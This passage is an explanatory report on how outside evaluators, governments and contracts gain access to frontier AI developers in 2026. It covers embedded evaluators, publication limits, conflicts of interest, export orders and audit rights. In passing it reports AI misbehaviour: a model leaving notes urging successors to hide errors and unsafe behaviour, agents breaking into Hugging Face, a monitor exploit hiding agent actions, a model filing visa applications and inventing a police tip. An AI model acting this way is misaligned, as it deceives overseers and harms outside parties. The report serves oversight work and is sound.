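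The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. They worked on OpenAI computers that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later said it had fixed all those that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this when they announced their findings on 22 October (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

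OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The reviewers had been able to disclose redactions on their own authority in some earlier work, but agreed not to do so here. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying CNBC, adds that the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of the system. When the summary appeared, the system it described was three months old and OpenAI had since expanded it.

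This was some of the deepest access in any of the reviews, but the public learned little from it. The depth of the access may well have contributed to the secrecy. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals, and a developer with this fear has more reason to restrict publication when it lets people read its code. OpenAI has since announced longer arrangements with four outside assessors.

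### What consent adds, and whom it leaves out

METR has also tested models without any help from their developers. Its *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments up to September 2026. Three had no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Such tests miss whatever a company keeps private. For example, Hugging Face could see an attack on its servers, but OpenAI held the messages and reasoning text that pointed to the agents' purpose.

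The other 19 assessments had the developers' cooperation, and 18 of them concerned only OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Google and Meta appear only in the four-company report that avoided comparisons. Amazon has worked with METR on a pilot, and xAI has given METR access to models, but METR lists no published assessment of either company.

The companies that invite reviewers may plausibly be the safest ones, which would make the industry look better on the record than it is, but this is hard to establish. OpenAI invited investigators after a serious failure, so the record also contains some very bad news about a cooperative company. A company that never invites anyone may have a clean record because nobody has looked.

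OpenAI's contract terms suggest a more definite bias, because the tests with the greatest effect on a developer's decision could be among the hardest to publish. The sample clauses that OpenAI published require an assessor to keep findings from an unreleased model confidential unless the company approves disclosure in writing. If an outside test were alarming enough to make OpenAI cancel a release, the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone.

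The problem of companies withdrawing unannounced would be easier to fix. METR could publish the number of companies that began an assessment, without naming those that left or giving their reasons. Readers would then know whether all four companies had stayed or only four of six. Some companies might refuse to join on those terms, because there are so few frontier developers that an observer could probably guess who had withdrawn.

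## Evaluators inside the company: the terms agreed in 2026

METR had to negotiate access separately for each review. In September 2026, two developers promised steadier access through embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of the resources its staff use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every frontier developer to give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* summarises their duties as making sure the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing the models' alignment, meaning how far the models pursue what their developers intend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic,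 according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, and even an engineer can't read the board papers. But an employee can usually follow up a suspicion without asking the company first, by searching the code, reading the office chat or asking a colleague. An evaluator who needs permission for each of these steps has much less than employee-like access, even if the company eventually agrees to most of the requests.

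### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, which will do the work through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Faculty's staff will test and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's, so that evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

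The arrangement is not exclusive. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture may evaluate other developers and that Anthropic said it would add more evaluators within weeks.

Anthropic was much less definite about the terms. It acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and that many details were still undecided. That left open, for example, whether Accenture could publish a finding that Anthropic disliked.

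### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November and published more detail, which gave its critics more to object to. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the company's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord.

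| Evaluator | What it assesses | What the developer offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's, including to training and staff | Many details undecided at the announcement |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, flagged behaviour, some researchers | Four months; agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI selects |
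| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
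| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

The four agreements differ a lot in how much the public will learn. Apollo will publish two full reports. Goodfire will publish some of what it finds as the work progresses, but its job is mainly to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Transluce may examine unreleased models but can't tell the public about those that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

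### Apollo's four claims

A team of six from Apollo will look for what Apollo calls subversion, in which a model tries to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. In a recent example, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

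Apollo will test four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's post in his newsletter, thezvi:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

To test the claim about training, Apollo can read relevant code and data, as well as results from reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards the model received and, where available, its reasoning text. A run in which the model earned a high reward for hiding a mistake would count against the claim. Apollo can also query checkpoints, which may show when in training a bad tendency appeared.

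The claim about detectable reasoning supports the one about internal use. If a model can plan to disable a monitor without writing down anything suspicious, clean reasoning records are weak evidence that it never tried.

The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is much like the invented developer's claim about its 1 million agent runs. Both are about what happened over a period, so the choice of period matters. Suppose that developer had agreed to open only its September runs, on three of its eight models. An auditor could clear all of those runs and still know nothing about July or the other five models. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a similar worry among researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, who said the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Apollo has at least kept the right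 to list the questions it could not assess.

OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report.

Apollo may not publish information from those conversations unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in October. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the monitoring logs, but if it has no access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but apparently may not report what the engineer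 said.

There is a reasonable case for the rule, since engineers can be mistaken and an attestation makes the company answerable for what they said. But when Apollo asks for one, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard, and with a short list of approved interviewees it might easily guess who said it.

The publication terms are better than those METR accepted in June, which required OpenAI to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, with the same exception. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work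 "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

A ban on hiding unfavourable findings is hard to apply when publishing them could also create a security risk. A flaw in a monitoring system would embarrass OpenAI and help an attacker, so the company could honestly cite security while removing the most damaging evidence from the report. Readers would then have Apollo's conclusion but could not check it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) also points out this difficulty.

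### What METR proposed and what it was given

In October METR had published its own proposal for assessing alignment at a developer. METR wanted to find the worst plausible outcomes of the developer's AI agents. Its experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack.

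OpenAI gave it one training run. In a footnote to its announcement, the company acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which it describes as a broad survey of misalignment.

Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more, subject to agreed resources and safety arrangements, whereas in the August investigation it had to keep to seven agreed questions. This freedom may allow METR to draw fairly strong conclusions about the largest reinforcement learning run, including about failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

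It won't be able to extend that finding to the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test that involved more than one model. If something similar happened next month during a test of another model, the agreement probably wouldn't cover the records. The second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, could fill part of that gap. OpenAI intends it to be broader than the exercise METR carried out in the summer, but in November the two had not agreed on its scope.

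None of the four agreements covers the first job Amodei described, which was checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mowshowitz makes this point in thezvi, and it seems right. The closest thing is a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce hope to begin in early 2027. Transluce would then learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

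Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, gives other reasons why the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. She told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even if all of that is true, an employee does not need the company's approval for each colleague they talk to. OpenAI has arranged four useful research projects but has not yet kept Altman's promise.

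### Who pays the evaluator, and what else it sells

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It says it is doing so now because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet. An evaluator whose client can decline to renew the contract has a reason to keep the client happy, even if nobody mentions it.

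Accenture also does much other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group focused on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues install for customers. Accenture would face the same kind of conflict at OpenAI, with which it had announced a similar partnership a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

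On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator. Under the conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator should also accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. These conditions would allow Anthropic to pay an evaluator a fixed fee, but they are hard to reconcile with Accenture and Anthropic's joint business group and the 30,000 trained consultants.

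METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no funding from AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free use of models. Anthropic has been discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own money. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, according to thezvi. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to report impartially on a possible buyer. Goodfire's work is meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its findings are probably best read as those of a specialist contractor.

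The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists what he considers loopholes in the standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

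He illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator, Andy, whose sister works at the company he is assessing. During the evaluation she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares. Andy also worries that he won't be invited to do the next evaluation if his report is critical.

Bak-Coleman concludes that the evaluations are "clearly captured", but his list of loopholes doesn't establish that. A gap in a conflict-of-interest policy shows only that an evaluator could be biased without breaking the rules. Most of the gaps could also be fixed, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and wait before accepting one. Andy's worry about the next invitation is harder to address, because even an evaluator that takes no fees can lose future access if the developer chooses whom to invite back. METR takes no fees and has still admitted that its need for good relations with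 developers affected how it wrote and redacted reports.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

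Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property, and the researchers say in their joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before passing it on.

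OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but the company has not said publicly what the three did.

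The public evidence does not settle who is right. Companies often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. For an evaluator, though, the effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff may matter more than their cause. OpenAI employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with outsiders, and they can't tell from the company's statement what contact is allowed. The three warned in their letter that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, an evaluator could interview a dozen approved employees and learn less than METR learned from Korbak.

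Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. In a statement on X, OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. It signed an agreement with METR in November, but all three researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni says that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, which would have left them with far less than an employee has.

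### Why the companies limit access

The Straits Times reports that the companies fear leaks to rivals, which is understandable when an evaluator such as Accenture may work for several developers at once. A copied checkpoint or a description of a monitor's blind spots would also help an attacker. OpenAI says it designed its terms to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, told NPR that assessors are getting some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

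The dismissed researchers answer that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. An assessor who may see only agreed models and speak only to selected people depends on the company to reveal where the problems are.

OpenAI's experience suggests that it could loosen some of these limits safely. In last summer's pilot review of its monitoring system, the visiting researchers had to leave their OpenAI computers in the building, but they still found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. A rule about devices can stop people from taking files away without limiting which files they read. Evaluators could still remember ideas, so a developer could also ask them to wait some months before working for a competitor, which would protect its secrets and reduce the conflicts that Bak-Coleman describes.

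### Clauses to insist on

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that evaluators produce useful results once they are inside a company. That depends largely on the terms they negotiate before they start. The clauses below follow from the agreements and disputes of 2026.

| Clause | What the conclusion loses without it |
|---|---|
| The developer lists all its models, training runs and periods of use, and the evaluator chooses among them | A clean result covers only what the developer offered |
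| The evaluator searches code, logs and staff chat directly | The evaluator can't tell whether important records are missing |
| The evaluator chooses interviewees and meets them in private, and the developer promises not to punish them for talking | An absence of complaints is no longer evidence that staff have none |
| The evaluator may report what employees said, without naming them, and print the developer's reply beside it | Facts that exist only in people's memories reach the public only if the developer attests to them |
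| The evaluator publishes its conclusions without approval and marks every redaction | Readers can't distinguish a good result from an edited one |
| The developer may not end the work because of a finding, and the evaluator may announce an early end | The published reports may be only those that went well |
| The parties fix and disclose any payment in advance, and the evaluator has no other significant business with the developer | Readers have to discount favourable findings, though unfavourable ones remain credible |
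| The evaluator returns to test any fixes | The report describes faults without showing whether they remain |

An evaluator will rarely get all of these and should be prepared to trade. Giving up detail in the published report does the least harm. A finding that the monitor missed half of the planted actions is useful even if the report doesn't explain how the evaluators planted them. Choice over models, periods and records matters much more, because careful work on a sample that the developer picked can't reveal what is in the rest. The last thing to give up is the right Apollo kept, to say publicly what it asked for and did not get, because this lets readers at least see which rows of the table are missing.

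## Government testing by agreement and under pressure

Government testers, like private ones, usually need a developer's consent. But a government also buys software, controls exports and prosecutes crimes, so a developer may agree to a request it could lawfully refuse. The US government applied strong pressure of this kind in 2026.

### Two institutes that have to ask

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) were both founded as AI Safety Institutes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the new names as part of a shift from safety towards national security. Neither body is a regulator, and both need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

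The US institute signed the first American agreements, memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Access after release is useful because a developer can change a model's safeguards or connect new tools to it at any time. But the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests, and they did not cover other frontier developers.

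If a developer refuses to hand over a model, neither institute can order it to. The institute can still test the public version like any other customer and tell ministers or other agencies about the refusal. It could also tell the public, but CAISI may have lost that option. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after President Trump signed the June 2026 executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

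The institutes' lack of enforcement power may also help them get access. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. A company may be more willing to show a fault to testers who can't fine it.

### The 30-day preview

The June order created a separate arrangement. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead it, while CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role. The text in the Federal Register sets out the process:

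1. The agencies develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
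4. The developer and the government select those partners together.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to release it to partners on 1 December and to everyone else on 15 December, the government could start testing on 1 November. A draft from May allowed 90 days. Trump reportedly delayed signing that draft after objections from the industry and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

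The order requires protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. It does not specify whether testers may read the model's reasoning text, switch off its safeguards or inspect its weights. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model could be dangerous in other ways and still fall outside the arrangement. The order also does not give testers the company's logs, so even a good test of whether a model can break into a server could not show whether the invented developer's agents did so in their 1 million runs.

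The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. That week the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), but the administration did not publish the result.

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review such models before release, but argues that it could publish its thresholds without revealing its methods. The US government, for example, has long published the key length at which encryption software becomes subject to export controls, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A comparable threshold for AI would let developers predict whether their models will face review. She also wants developers to be free to release a model if the government's review period runs out, unless it invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons.

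The secrecy also makes a favourable result hard to use. If a developer advertises that its model completed the government's review, a hospital thinking of buying the model can't find out which tests the government ran or how well it performed.

### Two releases in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control directive. The directive required the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The company suspended both models for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying, according to RUSI.

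Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that would let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Two days before the directive, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, but it objected that this use of power was neither fair nor based on facts. The models stayed offline for 19 days by De Mooy's count, or 18 by other accounts.

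On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

In March the Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the military to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation affected customers only where they used Claude directly in their contracts with the department. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court. RUSI argues that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access.

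Anthropic apparently expects the pressure to continue. The registration statement for its planned share sale lists licensing restrictions and selective targeting by government bodies among its business risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Such filings describe what might happen, so the list is evidence of the company's worries rather than the government's plans.

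### Whether this is licensing without a statute

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single step created one. The administration sets standards that nobody outside it can read, helps decide who gets early access, and has influenced when two companies could offer their models to the public. Conner also argues that after the order against Anthropic, a request to OpenAI carried an implicit threat.

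He worries especially about favouritism. If the criteria are unpublished, an administration could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. But he accepts that a president may need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

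Dean Ball's worry that a licensing body would hold too much power seems to apply at least as strongly to an unpublished process run from the White House. A company that suspected a statutory agency of favouring a rival could check the agency's decisions against published rules.

The administration says taking part is voluntary, and the June order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. For its directive to Anthropic, the government used a separate power over exports. The directive referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, wording that also appears in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Conner complains that Trump took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. This complaint is more convincing about OpenAI's delay than about the order to Anthropic, for which the government at least claimed a legal basis.

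An American developer may still release a model without asking the government, but it can't be confident the model will stay available. The government therefore has something closer to an unpredictable veto than a licensing power. The evidence for a veto comes from only two releases in one month, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as its work for the government.

A veto gives an auditor much less evidence than a licence does. Unlike a reactor licence, the export order did not require the developer to keep records or admit inspectors, and it removed customers' access without giving testers any. The government can threaten such an order to persuade a developer to accept tests, but the developer would still negotiate what the testers see.

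De Mooy concludes that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models under the framework. The exception she mentions is the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A developer's legal position in late 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Government request | May the developer lawfully refuse? | What might follow a refusal |
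|---|---|---|
| Let the government assess whether a model is covered | Yes | Officials may judge the model on weaker evidence |
| Give up to 30 days' access before partners receive it | Yes | Less say over the choice of partners, and possibly pressure elsewhere |
| Limit a launch to selected partners | Yes | Possibly an export-control order |
| Obey an export-control order | No, unless a court blocks the order | Legal penalties |

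### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On 29 September, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

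Each signatory promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. The outside assessor must determine "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

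That is a modest task, because controls can work as intended and still be inadequate. If the hypothetical developer's monitor covers only one internet gateway, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor worked as intended even if an agent had broken into another company by a different route.

Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. The Accord's published commitments also do not specify which records an auditor may see or whether the auditor may publish its findings. OpenAI has already cited its agreements with embedded evaluators as support for its commitments under the Accord, and those agreements vary widely on both points.

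The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They are to hire an auditor by the end of the month, and to announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment. Reuters reports that minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, the date by which the companies also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance. A company may therefore sign its auditor's contract before settling the standards the auditor will check. An auditor negotiating in December should ask for the right to comment on those standards and to widen the work once they exist.

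The Accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that breaks these promises faces no penalty under it. Trump has called it "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding". A company that missed the December deadline would probably be somewhat embarrassed. If it also falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its controls, general law on deceiving consumers could apply, but the offence would be the false statement, not the missed deadline.

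According to the Accord, it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops. Until then, the companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Those concerns could also make companies cautious about agreeing on common terms for auditors, which would be among the more useful things to standardise.

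### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

The Force soon had to deal with an incident. On 8 October, Anthropic told officials that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications to the State Department's live website in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. The department processed none of them. Anthropic had found most of its recent cases of this kind through a review of transcripts that it began only in July. In another case, on 18 July, a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip on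 28 September and told the police nine days later.

On 9 October the Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent it from happening again. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media. The article notes that the Force did not name a penalty for failing to report.

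The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

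The Force apparently has no statutory power of its own to require these reports. Its charter directs it to review how companies now report incidents and to recommend better federal responses "under existing authorities", according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has said consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harms from AI. Those laws may allow action after an incident has hurt someone, but they do not create a general duty to report it to the Force.

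Ignoring the demand would still be risky for a developer, because the Force's members and partners have other legal powers. Ferguson's agency can order companies to produce documents. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The June order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Each agency would need its own legal grounds to act, and a developer's refusal to report to the Force would not provide them.

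These connections may also discourage full reporting. If a developer tells the Force about an agent's break-in, officials there can pass the account to investigators, so the developer's lawyers may keep the report short. An auditor should treat such a report as a safety claim made on a particular date and ask for the transcripts and network logs behind it.

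## Access rights written into contracts

A developer can easily refuse a government that merely asks to test its model, but it has more to lose when the government is a customer and has made testing a term of the sale. An insurer or investor can likewise make testing a condition of coverage or investment.

An audit right in a contract usually covers only what concerns the holder's interest. A customer can inspect the service it buys, and an investor can inspect the accounts, but neither necessarily gets to see an unreleased model.

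### Who can ask, and what they get to inspect

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives banks unusually strong audit rights. It requires financial companies to write unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit into contracts with technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. The bank may send an outside auditor, and its regulator gets the same rights. A small bank doesn't need much bargaining power, because a supplier that rejects the clause loses this kind of work throughout the EU. But a bank that uses a developer's model for fraud checks could inspect only what supports those checks, which probably wouldn't include the developer's next model.

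An investor's inspection right mostly concerns money. The US National Venture Capital Association's model agreement for start-ups lets major investors visit the premises, examine the books and records, and question the officers. The company may withhold anything it considers in good faith to be a trade secret, and a developer could easily claim that its training methods qualify. Investors have more power before they pay, when they can make an audit a condition of investing. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to potential acquirers under controlled terms.

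Many developers depend on machines run by cloud providers. Amazon Web Services' acceptable use policy allows Amazon to investigate suspected violations and disable the resources involved, and customers agree to help fix the problem. The policy helps to stop abuse but gives Amazon no general right to check a customer's safety claims. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in developers and sell those developers' models, so they have reasons not to demand too much of them. Cloud providers' usage records may be more useful to an auditor than their contracts.

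Insurers can demand evidence before they agree to cover a loss. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that links certification to insurance. Its founder told Fortune (2025) that insurers "can often enforce that you do take certain steps in order to get certified". Certified companies undergo an audit of their policies, controls and technical safeguards, with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, according to LRQA, an audit firm that sells related services. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get insurance for such agents based on the certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involved more than 5,000 simulations modelled on real failures.

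Testing every quarter suits a product that changes often. An insurer that pays for failures also has a reason to look for them, though it may not want to scare off customers while selling policies. A buyer should still ask which agent, model version and tools the auditor examined, because a certificate for a company's customer-service agent doesn't cover its coding agent.

### One clause, taken apart

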